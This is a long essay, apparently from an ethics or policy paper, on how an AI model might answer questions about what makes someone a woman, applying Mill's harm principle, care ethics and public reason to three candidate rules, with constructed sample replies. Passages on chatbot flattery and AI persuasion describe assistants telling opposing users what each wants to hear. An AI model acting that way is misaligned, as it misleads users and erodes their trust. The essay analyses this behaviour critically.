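| The gender role one wants | Frustrating the wish can hurt, but nobody has a claim to treatment under unjustified norms |
| The gender norms one has internalised | People may regret having internalised them, and denying that the norms are part of who they are may help |
| The gender norms one endorses | Endorsing an unjustified norm gives other people no duty to apply it |

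The last three objections depend on her view that gender norms are unjustified. She means rules that hold people to different standards of virtue, appearance or work because of their sex. She exempts norms that follow from a general principle plus a fact about bodies, such as offering smear tests to people with a cervix. A natural-law philosopher who thinks the sexes have different callings will reject this view, and so will some trans people who value being held to the norms of the other sex.

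Gheaus argues that everyone has a claim against being pressed into the role of a woman or a man, and that a person who particularly rejects her assigned role suffers a further wrong. She concludes that others have a stringent duty not to hold a trans woman to the norms of manhood, but no duty to treat her according to the norms of womanhood. She recommends accepting the pronouns people ask for unless an overriding reason counts against it, though she would prefer a single gender-neutral pronoun for everybody in public dealings.

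Gheaus's explanation works only if "he" implies a gender role. A speaker who uses "he" just to mean male, and has no expectations specific to men, can deny imposing anything. Gheaus could answer that people increasingly hear pronouns as gender terms, whatever the speaker intends.

Kapusta's account is easier to use with Mill's principle because it describes damage to health, self-respect and access to services. The wrong that Gheaus describes could occur without any such damage. Mill's principle covers it only if freedom from imposed gender roles is one of the interests that people should treat as rights. He might have agreed, since she traces her own objection to gender norms back to him. Even so, one unwanted "he" in a private chat looks more like inconsiderate conduct than definite damage, whereas an official or employer who does it every day may well cause harm. (An integrity right would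 not depend on showing damage at all.)

### The health evidence

If misgendering damages trans people's health, those who are addressed as they wish should be healthier. Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018), in *Chosen Name Use is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms*, looked for this pattern among 129 trans and gender-nonconforming young people in three American cities. Healio (2018) reports that they were aged 15 to 21 and 74 used a chosen name instead of their birth name. Interviewers asked them whether they could use their preferred name at home, at school, at work and with friends.

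Transgender youths who could use their chosen name in more settings reported fewer depressive symptoms and less suicidal thinking and behaviour, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Gender Inclusive Biology's *Using chosen names reduces odds of depression and suicide in transgender youths* reports a 29% reduction in suicidal thoughts for a single setting.

Despite that title, the study shows an association and cannot show that using the chosen name caused the difference. Parents who use a chosen name are likely to be supportive in other ways, and Russell and colleagues treat use of the name as a proxy for affirmation. A young person who is less depressed may also find it easier to ask people to use a new name.

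Other studies have mixed results. *Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status* found no association between a name change and mood disorders, anxiety disorders or suicide attempts among 357 young people referred for gender dysphoria. In Australia, *Mental health and wellbeing outcomes* linked legal recognition to less distress and lower odds of suicidal thoughts (odds ratio 0.59), but found no such link for social affirmation. These results do not contradict the 2018 study outright, because a person can change their name and still live with people who won't use it.

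Reviewers disagree about how much to infer from such studies. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, which makes recommendations for South Africa, describes an earlier review of 11 studies that reported protective effects of chosen names among adolescents and no evidence of harm from social transition. It adds that small samples and cross-sectional designs limit the research. The Cass Review in England drew on systematic reviews from the University of York, including *Impact of social transition in relation to gender for children and adolescents* (Hall, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). According to *Implications of the Cass Review for health policy governing gender medicine*, the Cass Review considered the evidence for social transition weak. The South African review argues that agreement across many kinds of study strengthens confidence in the direction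 of an effect even when formal certainty is low. That is reasonable if the studies have different flaws, but much less so if they share one, such as the difficulty of separating the effect of a chosen name from that of a supportive family.

Suicide is rarer than suicidal thoughts, so researchers need much larger groups to study it. Ruuska, Tuisku and colleagues (2024), in *All-cause and suicide mortalities among adolescents and young adults*, used Finnish national registers to compare 2,083 people who had attended gender identity clinics before the age of 23 with 16,643 people of the same age and birthplace. They followed the clinic group for six and a half years on average. Seven people in the clinic group and 13 in the comparison group died by suicide. The clinic group's rate was 0.51 suicides per 1,000 person-years, about four times the comparison group's rate of 0.12.

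The clinic group had also received far more psychiatric treatment. After adjusting for this, Ruuska and colleagues estimated its risk at 1.8 times that of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.8). They conclude that gender dysphoria does not in itself appear to predict suicide.

Their data cannot support a very firm conclusion either way. There were so few deaths that the interval runs from a lower risk than the comparison group's to one nearly five times as high. Adjusting for psychiatric care is also a problem. If hostile treatment makes some trans people depressed and they see a psychiatrist as a result, the adjustment removes part of the effect that Kapusta is worried about. The study does count against telling users that a wrong pronoun will drive somebody to suicide, since about 0.3% of the clinic group died by suicide and the researchers did not record anyone's pronouns.

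Neither the 2018 study nor the Finnish one tested the effect of an assistant's words. Russell's participants described settings with parents, teachers, employers and friends, and a young person rejected by such people can lose a home or a job. A program's choice of pronoun has no such consequences. It might still matter to a lonely user who talks to the program every day, but applying either study to her would be guesswork.

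### Disclosure and wrong information

Revealing that someone is trans can cause harm of a kind Mill would recognise, whichever conception of gender is correct. The person may face abuse or lose work. Kapusta notes that trans women whom others take to be women from birth can live under constant threat of exposure. A gender-critical reader can oppose exposing them while believing they are men.

The three rules create this risk to different degrees. An assistant that applies the sex-based rule to individuals will write "he" for a trans woman whose colleagues know her only as a woman, exposing her in a routine file summary. The identity-based rule avoids that mistake, but an assistant following it can still expose her by adding the word "trans" in an effort to be helpful. A report-the-dispute rule that covers only definitions gives no guidance on how to write the summary. Whichever rule a developer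 chooses, it needs to separately instruct the assistant not to reveal or guess that a person is trans unless the task requires it.

False medical or legal information is the other case where the harm does not depend on who is right about womanhood. Suppose Laura asks an assistant which cancer tests someone her age should have. If it reasons that she is a woman and gives the standard list for women, it will leave out her prostate. If it reasons that she is a man, it may overlook the effects of the hormones she takes. Both errors come from relying on a category instead of the medical facts, and the assistant can avoid them by asking about her organs and treatment.

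Legal advice can go wrong in the same way. An assistant following the identity-based rule could tell a British employer that a trans woman counts as a woman under the Equality Act, which has been wrong since the UK Supreme Court's 2025 ruling. One following the sex-based rule could tell a trans man in New York City that he can't change the sex marker on his birth certificate. The harm principle gives a developer a strong reason to keep the assistant from putting either definition ahead of the relevant law or medical facts.

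### People whose beliefs others treat as bigotry

Mill thought that in the England of his day, social intolerance had become a greater threat to opinion than legal penalties. He wrote that it killed nobody but led people to disguise their views or stop trying to spread them. He also thought insults do more damage to an unpopular opinion than to a popular one, because they frighten its holders into silence and discourage others from listening.

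Which opinion is unpopular depends on the place. A gender-critical lecturer may keep quiet in her university department, and a member of a conservative church may be afraid to tell fellow members that trans women are women. Either may lose income by speaking. Gheaus cites a 2019 British case in which an employment tribunal ruled that Maya Forstater's beliefs about sex did not qualify for legal protection. An appeal tribunal reversed that ruling in 2021.

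An assistant adds to this pressure when it answers a question about single-sex hospital wards with a warning about hatred, or tells a user that only an ideologue could call a trans woman a woman. If repeated slights can erode a trans person's self-respect, they can presumably erode other people's too. Kapusta's definition covers only slights against members of marginalised groups, so her defenders may reply that most gender-critical people fall outside it. That is a good reason to expect greater damage to people who meet slights everywhere, but it doesn't show that other people are unharmed, and Mill's principle protects individuals whatever group they belong to.

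The harm is contempt, or the fear of losing one's standing. Reading a good argument against one's view is not a harm in Mill's sense, even if it hurts. A developer that tried to protect users' confidence by never letting its assistant contradict them would deprive them of the opposing arguments Mill thought they most needed.

### Narrowing public opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that assistants can change minds, which they would need to do to be effective instruments of social tyranny. In three of the paper's four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

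In the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion by about 14 points more than the control conversations did. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for weeks and stood to win cash prizes. When the researchers re-surveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect in that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

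Three features of these experiments limit what they show about a default stance. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and a developer can build in a definition without doing that. The models' advantage also seemed to come from the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 in a conversation. When the researchers made the models write short, slow messages with about 12 claims, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. "A woman is an adult human female" is a single claim, so on this evidence it should change few minds by itself. Finally, the participants rated policies, and a person's belief about what a woman is may be more closely tied to her sense of who she is, and harder to shift, than her view of a policy.

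Other findings give reason to take the influence seriously. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Yousefi and Madsen's study of chatbots that were not instructed to persuade as evidence that ordinary exchanges can shift political views. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that AI conversations can change voters' preferences. Some people consult an assistant daily, and the new experiments do not test whether the effects of many conversations add up. Inaccurate claims also persuaded the participants about as well as accurate ones, so the developer has more influence than the audience over whether one-sided answers are at least true.

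If rival campaigners all depend on a few models, power may pass to the companies that build them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies can decide "which positions their models will, and will not, argue for". On gender, that choice would matter more than a one-line definition. An assistant that argues well for only one conception of gender gives that side a large supply of good arguments and denies the other side the same help. If it argues both cases equally well, it could leave people better informed, as Mill hoped discussion would.

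A narrowing of opinion harms the public, but no single answer causes it, so Mill's principle gives little ground for banning any particular definition. It does support testing whether assistants give more help to some views than to others, publishing the results and criticising developers whose products do badly.

### The verdict on the three rules

The harm principle does not justify forbidding any of the three rules for general statements. A user who reads a definition she rejects is at most offended. The larger social harms that Kapusta and her gender-critical opponents foresee are possible, but they are reasons for opposite choices, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a short definition contributes little to either harm.

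On Mill's case for discussion, some rules are still better than others. Reporting the dispute is the best default for a general-purpose assistant, provided the assistant presents each view as its defenders would. A developer may instead adopt the sex-based or the identity-based rule if it tells users and the assistant argues the opposing case in full when asked. If the developer also instructs the assistant to withhold or belittle that case, it decides the question for its users in the way Mill condemned, whichever definition it prefers. Critics may then say so publicly, but the law should not intervene.

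An assistant should be more careful with words aimed at a particular person. The evidence that names affect health is modest, but using the name and pronouns a user has given takes the assistant almost no effort and takes nothing away from public discussion. A trans woman who asks for help with her tax return already knows that some people think she is a man, so an assistant that applies the sex-based rule to her tells her nothing new. For similar reasons, an assistant should not tell a woman who says she has no gender identity that she must have one. What it should say when either of them asks its opinion is a separate question.

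When a user writes about somebody else, her own freedom of speech also counts. An assistant that changed the pronouns in her email against her wishes would restrict her speech to prevent a harm that, for one email, may be slight. It can respect her choice and still refuse to out a trans colleague to people who do not know. Repeated abuse of a named individual is different, because it is closer to Mill's example of speech to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. An assistant may help write an article arguing that trans women are men, and another calling that view bigoted. It should not help send a particular trans woman a stream of messages telling her that she is a man, or a particular feminist a stream of messages calling her a bigot who deserves to lose her job.

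## What care ethics asks of an assistant

Care ethics starts from the needs of particular people. By its standard, an assistant can fail a frightened person who asks it for help even if it harms no one in Mill's sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces the approach mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who argued in the 1980s that established moral theories had a male bias.

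### Caring as a relationship and as a practice

Noddings, in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, starts with two people, a carer and a cared-for. The carer sets aside her own values until she has heard what the other person is going through, and then feels moved to respond. The cared-for completes the relation by acknowledging her effort, which can be as simple as a baby's smile or a patient's sigh of relief. Noddings distinguishes the needs people express from the needs others assume they have. For example, some teachers decide what all students must learn before meeting them, while others listen first and work, at least partly, with what the students say they need.

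Held (2004) observes in *Care and Justice in the Global Context* that theories of justice tend to start from free and equal individuals who enter relations voluntarily. Many relations, such as those between parents and children, are unequal and unchosen, and Held thinks trust and responsiveness matter in them at least as much as fairness. A user's relation to an assistant is usually voluntary but hardly equal, since the user can't see how its developer trained it.

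In *Defining Care*, Tronto (2008) objects to treating care as mainly a feeling, or as something that passes only between two people. She describes it as a practice with four phases, and *The Capacity to Care* (2026) sets out the moral quality she attaches to each. Suppose a user wants help with a letter telling her family that she has changed her name. Attentiveness means noticing what she needs, which may be better wording or advice on whether to send the letter. Responsibility means taking on the need or finding someone who can. An assistant can draft the letter, but it can't house her if her parents throw her out. Competence means doing the work well, so a kind letter that gets the law on name changes wrong is poor care. Responsiveness means checking how she receives the help. If she says the draft sounds like an apology, the assistant should revise it rather than defend it.

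### Four people who ask what makes someone a woman

Imagine four users who each type "What makes someone a woman?" and then add a little more.

- A trans girl of fifteen adds, "My dad says I'll never be one, and I can't stop crying."
- A woman who regrets her transition adds, "I lived as a man for six years, and now I think it was a mistake."
- A father adds, "My son says he is one. I don't believe it, and we've stopped talking."
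- A woman who has left a violent husband adds, "I need a refuge that only takes females."

The girl has asked for a definition, but her distress is more urgent. An attentive reply uses the name she gives and asks what happened, whether she is safe and whether there is an adult she trusts. If she mentions wanting to die, the assistant needs to direct her to emergency help, and a theory of gender is no guide to doing that. A survey of three conceptions would be accurate but cold. A reply that followed the sex-based rule would repeat her father's verdict. The identity-based rule might comfort her, but it wouldn't help her get through the evening at home, and if she is unsure, it would make that harder for her to say.

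Noddings thinks lying is sometimes more caring than telling the truth. A developer should be wary of applying this to an assistant, whatever the assistant's stance on gender. A friend who lies out of kindness risks one friendship, but users who learn that an assistant says comforting things whether or not they are true have reason to doubt all its reassurance.

The woman who regrets her transition may regret an operation or the loss of friends, or she may be content with her body and regret only how fast everything happened, so the assistant should ask what she regrets. The sex-based rule implies that she was a woman all along, which some people in her position would welcome and others would hear as "I told you so". The identity-based rule implies that she really was a man while she identified as one, which she may now reject. The answers to her questions about hormones depend on which operations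 she has had, so she needs accurate general information and a doctor. The assistant shouldn't use her story as evidence, as campaigners on either side might want to.

The father could be the girl's own father. He already has a definition of a woman, and he seems to want his child to talk to him again. An assistant that corrects him under the identity-based rule will probably lose his attention, which won't help his child. If it simply agrees with him under the sex-based rule, it gives him another argument to use in the quarrel. It could instead help him tell his child that he sees the matter differently and still wants to know how things are at school. He doesn't have to give up his view to get this help. If he asks for a message meant to humiliate the child, the assistant can refuse. Noddings allows a carer to turn down a request she disapproves of, provided she tries to preserve the relation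 when she does so.

The woman who has left her husband needs a safe place tonight. She asked for one that takes only females, so a list of services "for women" is not enough if some of them admit trans women. The assistant should check each refuge's admission policy or tell her what to ask when she rings. The identity-based rule could send her to a refuge that doesn't meet her request, and a warning about exclusion would treat her fear as a fault. The sex-based rule serves her well, but it would serve a trans woman fleeing a violent partner badly if the assistant left out the refuges that would take her.

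### What follows for the three rules

Care ethics is concerned first with how an assistant treats a person and only then with definitions. It counts against both the sex-based rule and the identity-based rule as defaults for a general-purpose assistant, because each fixes what to tell users before the assistant knows what they need. The report-the-dispute rule has the same fault if the assistant recites the dispute to everybody, but it works well for a student who asks for help understanding the debate.

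A nurse can call a patient Kate because Kate has asked her to, regardless of the name on the chart or the nurse's view of what a woman is. An assistant can use a chosen name for the same reason, without endorsing a theory of gender. This reason applies less clearly to pronouns, because some people take "she" to express a belief. It also doesn't show that anyone has a right to be referred to by a particular pronoun.

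Services with a narrower purpose have more freedom. Tronto (2010) argues in *Creating Caring Institutions* that good institutional care depends on a clear purpose, attention to power and care that fits particular people. The staff of a helpline for trans teenagers, or of a support service for female victims of male violence, know something about who is calling and why. Each service could reasonably adopt a vocabulary that would be presumptuous in a general-purpose assistant.

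Byrne and Bettcher could both object that this verdict leaves out the truth about womanhood. It does, because care ethics offers no method for finding it. Competence still requires an assistant to get medical and legal facts right, but a developer that wants to know which conception of womanhood is correct will need another method.

### Whether to notice who the user is

Many developers try to make their models ignore identity because they regard it as a source of bias. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) reply in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* that ignoring identity is also a choice, and that it can "launder subordination as neutrality" where identity shapes how people live. In one of their examples, a model helps interpret a child's behaviour. Gender affects how children express distress, how teachers and clinicians read it, and how readily they consider autism or attention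 deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A model that leaves gender out can repeat the clinicians' oversights while appearing objective.

People on different sides of the gender dispute can use this argument. A gender-critical feminist can say that an assistant which avoids mentioning sex hides what happens to females because they are female. A trans man can say that generic advice about renting a flat hides the discrimination he may meet as a trans person.

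But users often don't say who they are, and guessing invites stereotypes. Dunivin and colleagues gave GPT-4o one-star reviews of doctors and asked whether a woman or a man had written each. At first it answered "woman" for 96% of the women's reviews and 90% of the men's, so it did little better than chance. When the researchers told it to consider emotional expression and style, its accuracy rose to 62%. Accuracy was 70% in the 79 cases where the model cited such evidence, but it still attributed 42% of the men's reviews in those cases to women. The model associated exclamation marks and open emotion with women, and directness and confrontation with men.

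Dunivin and colleagues present this as evidence that the model has a plausible picture of how women and men tend to express emotion. For an assistant that has to treat individuals well, the errors matter more, because it is most likely to misread people who depart from what others expect of their sex or gender, such as a blunt woman or an effusive man. The researchers also inferred the reviewers' gender from their first names, so the experiment can't show how the model would do with people whose names suggest the wrong gender.

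Dunivin and colleagues want models to consider which identities might be relevant, state their assumptions, ask for missing context and invite correction, rather than guess silently. When they interviewed five chatbots in November 2024, DeepSeek's model suggested asking users, before giving a recipe, whether they avoided any ingredients for religious, ethical or allergy reasons. The assistant would then know which ingredients to leave out without asking the user's religion. Similarly, an assistant can ask a patient which organs she has without asking her gender identity. Some users would find a question about gender identity intrusive, and others would think it presupposes a false theory. The interviews show only how some older chatbots described good behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the chatbots would ask such questions when a real user needed them to.

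### One policy for millions of strangers

Noddings separates caring for someone, which happens in a direct encounter, from caring about people one will never meet. Someone who donates to famine relief cares about the victims but has to trust an organisation to feed them, and may learn too late that they needed something else. A developer is in a similar position because it writes one policy for millions of strangers and doesn't take part in the conversations.

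Tronto is more hopeful about institutions than this suggests, but she warns that people who decide how to meet needs often work far from those who receive the care. She argues that an institution that presumes needs are fixed will probably do harm in trying to meet them. She prefers institutions that expect conflict and give people a place to argue about needs. For example, home-care workers visit clients separately, so she wants them to meet in paid time to compare problems and influence the rules.

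A developer could ask trans users, people who regret transition, parents and refuge workers to criticise its policy on gender before and after release. They would disagree with one another, and the developer would still have to choose. But a single policy can allow different answers for different users if it requires the assistant to find out what a user needs before giving her an account of womanhood she may not want.

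### Flattery and paternalism

Companies already collect one kind of response when users rate answers. Tronto doubts that satisfied customers have necessarily received good care. An assistant could tell a girl that her father is a bigot and, the same evening, tell her father that he is right to stand firm. Both might rate their conversations highly and be further apart the next day.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines how chatbots affirm what users tell them. It uses the narrative theorist James Phelan's distinction between the ethics of what a story contains and the ethics of how the teller relates to the audience. A developer that checks only for harmful content will miss the danger, because each sentence the chatbot writes to the father may be unobjectionable on its own. Unlike someone reading a novel, the father also can't talk it over with other readers, because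 nobody else is having his conversation.

Flattery is a problem for Noddings's theory because the theory makes the cared-for's acknowledgement part of caring, and people often acknowledge flattery warmly. Bennett, an education scholar at University College London, attributes to Noddings and Tronto the claim that an action is caring only if the recipient recognises it as caring, and he rejects that claim. A developer who agreed with Bennett could count an unwelcome reply as caring, such as one telling the father that his message will drive his child away.

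Dropping the requirement lets anyone claim to be caring for people who object. A paternalistic assistant might decide that the father needs re-educating, that the girl must never hear a doubt, or that the woman seeking a refuge needs a lesson in inclusion. Tronto describes a volunteer who brings a hot meal to someone with limited mobility. Feeding the recipient would be quicker, but she may prefer to feed herself. Tronto values the recipient's response because it shows whether the help met the need, but she warns that other people can distort the needs that disadvantaged people express. A developer should therefore treat a user's response as important but not conclusive evidence about the care.

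Randall (2018) argues in *Values in Good Caring Relations* that Held's list of possible caring values, which includes attentiveness, empathy and trustworthiness, overlooks competence and respect. These two values help to explain what goes wrong in each case. A flattering assistant may seem attentive but lack competence, because it leaves the father's problem as it was. A paternalistic one may give good advice, but it shows no respect for what he says he needs. The girl's age justifies somewhat more guidance than an adult should get, though a company is not her parent and a fifteen-year-old can explain much of what she needs.

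### The absent person, and Held's case for justice

If the father asks for a letter telling his daughter's school to use her old name, the assistant hears only his account. Noddings wants carers to meet needs when they can do so without harming others in the "web of care", but she gives no formula for weighing one person's need against another's. Tronto warns of parochialism, a carer's tendency to prefer those who are closest, and the person closest to an assistant is always the user.

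Paying closer attention to people's needs doesn't always resolve a conflict between them. If a woman who wants a female-only refuge and a trans woman both need the last bed in town, listening carefully to each will show that both are in danger, but it won't settle who should get the bed.

Held replies that care also needs justice. Parents should treat their children fairly, those who look after a frail old person should respect her autonomy when possible, and institutions that provide care should protect recipients' rights and avoid paternalism. She notes that traditional families provided care with little justice. By her standard, an assistant shouldn't be patient with the trans girl but lecture her father, or the reverse. It can help him write to the school about his view, but it should leave out his daughter's private medical details if the letter doesn't need them.

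This reply makes care ethics more plausible but less sufficient on its own. Held gives priority to care among family and friends and to justice in law, and a general-purpose assistant fits neither setting neatly. It resembles a friend when it comforts a girl, but the same assistant represents the state when a benefits office uses it.

Justice also addresses a feminist worry about care. Held quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that an emphasis on caring may help to confine women to "the nursery and the kitchen". A gender-critical feminist could add that women who ask for female-only refuges are told to be kinder, as though their own needs came last. Held insists that an ethics of care must include women's equality, so a woman may refuse to always give way. The trans woman's need for safety also counts, however "woman" is defined. Whether the town should fund another bed or another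 refuge depends on fairness and resources, and an assistant cannot settle that by its choice of words.

### Whether a model can care

Noddings holds that a carer must feel moved by another person's need. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), Almotahari argues that language models can't be cooperative speakers. He reasons that cooperative speakers respect their listeners by caring about getting things right for them, and that we ought to respect those who respect us, but that we don't owe language models that respect. He infers that models can't make assertions either. Someone who thinks models may deserve moral consideration will reject the premise that we owe them no such respect. If Almotahari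 is right, an assistant that writes "a woman is an adult human female" asserts nothing, but users will still read it as a claim, and the company remains answerable for training the model to produce it.

Care ethicists differ on how much the missing concern matters. Held says good care depends on motives as well as results. Noddings reports that Diemut Bubeck thinks the carer's attitude is irrelevant if she meets a need the other person cannot meet alone. Tronto prefers to speak of care when both the activity and the disposition are present, but she accepts that a nursing-home worker for whom checking vital signs is just a job is still doing caring work. An assistant that finds the right refuge could do caring work in this sense without feeling anything.

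Someone still has to take responsibility for the assistant's work. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes users whose AI counsellor appears to understand and care, while the law offers no clear way to assign responsibility if its advice harms them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) objects that chatbots offer "responsiveness without obligation", whereas care includes reciprocity and the possibility of repairing a relationship after a mistake. A developer can partly make up for this by giving users a way to complain and correcting the policy when they do. It should also stop the assistant from claiming to feel concern when there is no good reason to think it does.

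*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) uses care ethics to argue that designers should consider more than whether users feel better after a conversation. They should also ask how a chatbot affects users' ties to other people, their patterns of dependence and their ability to find support. For the fifteen-year-old, a good reply would make it easier to ring an aunt, a friend or a helpline. A reply could leave her more alone if it told her exactly what she hoped to hear about being a girl and kept her talking to the assistant until morning.

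## What a model may say to a user who disagrees

A default stance covers users who have not said what they think, but many users state a view. Suppose a woman reads an even-handed account of the three conceptions and writes back, "No. Gender identity is what makes someone a woman." The developer has to decide which replies its assistant may give her, and whether to treat a user who insists on the sex-based conception the same way.

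### The possible replies

In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) discuss several kinds of reply as ways to approximate political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They think complete neutrality is impossible because a moderate opinion is still an opinion, silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and training data and raters introduce biases that nobody knows how to remove completely. But they take from Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, so a developer can get closer to it.

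Their arguments count mainly against neutrality of effect. They accept that neutrality of justification, which public reason requires, may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance.

Four of their techniques concern a single reply. The table applies them to the woman's message and adds other things an assistant could do.

| Reply | What the assistant might do | Fisher and colleagues' name for it |
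|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't discuss that." | Refusal |
| Avoid the question | "Psychiatrists were using the term 'gender identity' by 1964." | Avoidance |
| Describe several views | "Some philosophers agree with you. Others think that sex decides it, or social position." | Reasonable pluralism |
| Assert a view and label it | "I'd say a woman is an adult human female, but that is one side of a dispute." | Output transparency |
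| Assert a view without a label | "A woman is an adult human female." | None |
| Correct a fact | If she adds that Britain's Equality Act agrees with her, tell her that it doesn't | None |
| Follow her wording | Write "assigned at birth" from then on because she does | None |
| Argue her side on request | Write the essay she asks for in defence of her view | None |
| Try to persuade her | Choose the arguments most likely to change her mind, and return to them if she resists | None |

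(Rawls used "reasonable pluralism" for a fact about free societies, whereas here it names a kind of reply.)

Each technique has a drawback. A refusal is easy to understand, but it can keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased overall. Avoidance can suggest an opinion by accident. If a user asks how much a government should spend on schools and the assistant states the current figure, she may think it approves of that amount. Quoting the Equality Act to someone who asked a philosophical question carries the same risk. Describing several views makes answers long, can make a weak view seem stronger than it is, and requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. A label helps the reader discount a one-sided answer, but the answer may still influence her.

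Fisher and colleagues describe three more techniques that apply to a whole system. Under uniform neutrality, the system gives the same answers regardless of what it knows about the user. Under reflective neutrality, it matches each user's leaning, much as a therapist repeats a patient's thoughts back to them. System transparency means publishing the system's biases. Their eighth technique, neutrality through diversity, lets people choose among many systems with different biases.

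Reflective neutrality would work badly on gender. The assistant would tell a gender-critical woman that women are adult human females and tell a trans woman that being a woman depends on gender identity, so each would believe that it agreed with her. This treats the two users equally but misleads at least one of them. Fisher and colleagues themselves warn that such a system may reinforce users' biases.

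They also tested how models reply, after deciding which reply each kind of question deserved. They wanted plain answers to 44 questions about voting and 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, refusals of 30 harmful requests, and either several views or a labelled one on 150 questions of political opinion. GPT-4 came closest to these targets. It described several views on 99.3% of the opinion questions and refused every harmful request, but it gave a plain answer to only 64.6% of the rights questions. Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the rights questions and avoided another 16.7%. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave biased answers to about 21% of the opinion questions, and Llama to about 8%. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, reports that open-source models were more biased overall and more likely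 to engage with harmful content.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the researchers call their choice of ideal replies subjective. Claude's result on rights still shows how the rule of reporting disputes can go wrong. Public reason allows an official assistant to report a disagreement about what a woman is, but not to treat anyone's equal rights as an open question, and a model that has learned to hedge on controversial topics may do both.

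The six cases below assume an adult using a general-purpose assistant at home. The sample replies are invented. Public reason binds a private developer only weakly, so its verdicts apply in full only when a public agency deploys the assistant.

### A demand for a one-sentence definition

A user writes, "What is a woman? One sentence, no waffle."

> *Constructed reply:* People use "woman" to mean an adult human female, anyone who identifies as a woman, or anyone whom society treats as one, and they disagree about which meaning is right.

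The reply keeps to the length he asked for without choosing a definition. A gender-critical user may still call it waffle, and a trans user may object that it puts the sex-based conception first. The assistant can vary the order, but it can't satisfy someone who thinks it's a mistake to report the disagreement at all.

Under public reason, an agency's assistant may not give either the sex-based or the identity-based definition as its own answer. The harm principle permits any of the three definitions, because a user who dislikes the answer is at most offended. A perfectionist developer may have its assistant assert a definition if it declares the stance and gives reasons, which will take more than one sentence. Under care ethics, the purpose of the sentence also matters. A learner of English, a student of philosophy and an employer reading the Equality Act need different sentences, and the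 assistant can offer to adapt its answer after giving one.

The user might reply, "Pick one." When users press its models to pick a side, OpenAI tells the models to remind them that the answer need not reflect the company's view. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant flips an imaginary coin and announces the result. That joke is harmless in most debates but a poor example to follow on gender, because users would quote the result as the assistant's verdict. The assistant can just say that it won't choose.

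### A user who says that trans women are men

Another user writes, "Trans women are men. Everyone knows it. Just say you agree."

> *Constructed reply:* I won't take a side on that. If "man" means an adult human male, your conclusion follows. People who think gender identity determines who is a man reject that definition, and many of them accept the same biology you do. I can give you the best argument for your view or the best objection to it.

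A user who demands agreement that trans women are women should get the same reply with the definitions swapped. This user's conclusion also follows if a woman is anyone who identifies as one, but people who define women by sex reject that premise. An assistant that agrees with one of these users and lectures the other has taken a side, even if each reply sounds reasonable on its own.

Under public reason, an official assistant may not agree with either user, because agreeing would commit the agency to a conception it can't justify to all citizens. Under the harm principle, it may agree, because the user hears only what he already believes and nobody else reads the reply. Mill's case for free discussion is still a reason to offer him the objection to his view.

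A perfectionist who values understanding would allow the assistant to agree with the user if his view is also its declared stance and it explains why. It should not agree merely because he told it to, since that would teach him nothing. Care ethics also counts against agreeing just to please him. He may be a father who is quarrelling with his child and wants something to quote at dinner. In that case, offering the best objection could also be unhelpful, and the assistant might do better to ask what has happened.

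### A user who says that the sex-based definition is bigotry

A third user writes, "Anyone who defines women by sex is a bigot. You agree, don't you?"

> *Constructed reply:* Holding that definition doesn't by itself show that someone is hostile to trans people, and some of its defenders support laws against discrimination. You may mean that the definition harms trans people whatever its defenders intend. Some philosophers argue that it does, and others disagree. I can help you make that argument.

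A user may say that anyone who believes trans women are men hates trans people. That claim is about the people who hold a view, so its closest counterpart is "Anyone who says trans women are women hates women," rather than "Trans women are men." The assistant can say more about either claim about hatred than about the definition of "woman," because what other people want or feel is partly an empirical matter. Lawford-Smith, for example, defends the sex-based conception and accepts that the state must protect trans people from discrimination. The user could answer that people sometimes support equal rights and still look down on those who receive them. So the assistant should claim only that holding the sex-based definition doesn't by itself prove hostility.

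If an official assistant agreed with her, it would be telling citizens that the government considers them bigots for holding a view that reasonable people hold. Public reason rules this out even more firmly than it rules out agreeing about the definition. The assistant may still acknowledge that bigotry exists. For example, it may say that someone who wants a benefits office to turn trans people away has rejected their equal standing.

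The harm principle permits the assistant to agree with the user in a private chat and help her write an article making the accusation. But an assistant that calls a group of people bigots in millions of chats adds to the social pressure on opinion that Mill feared. A perfectionist would value the reply's distinction between motives and effects, because the user can apply it to her own claim. A carer would also wonder whether the user has a particular person in mind, perhaps a sister who refuses to use her partner's new name. If so, she may want advice about that person more than agreement about a definition.

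### Pronouns for a user and for a colleague

A trans user asks for a short biography for her firm's website and adds, "Please refer to me as 'she'."

> *Constructed reply:* Priya Shah joined the firm in 2019. She advises small charities on tax.

An hour later a different user writes, "My colleague Dana is a man who says he's a woman. He's missed three Monday meetings. Write to our manager about it."

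> *Constructed reply:* Here is a draft: "Dana has missed the last three Monday meetings. Could we find a time that suits the whole team?" I left out that Dana is trans because it has no bearing on the meetings. I used Dana's name instead of a pronoun, but I can add one if you'd like.

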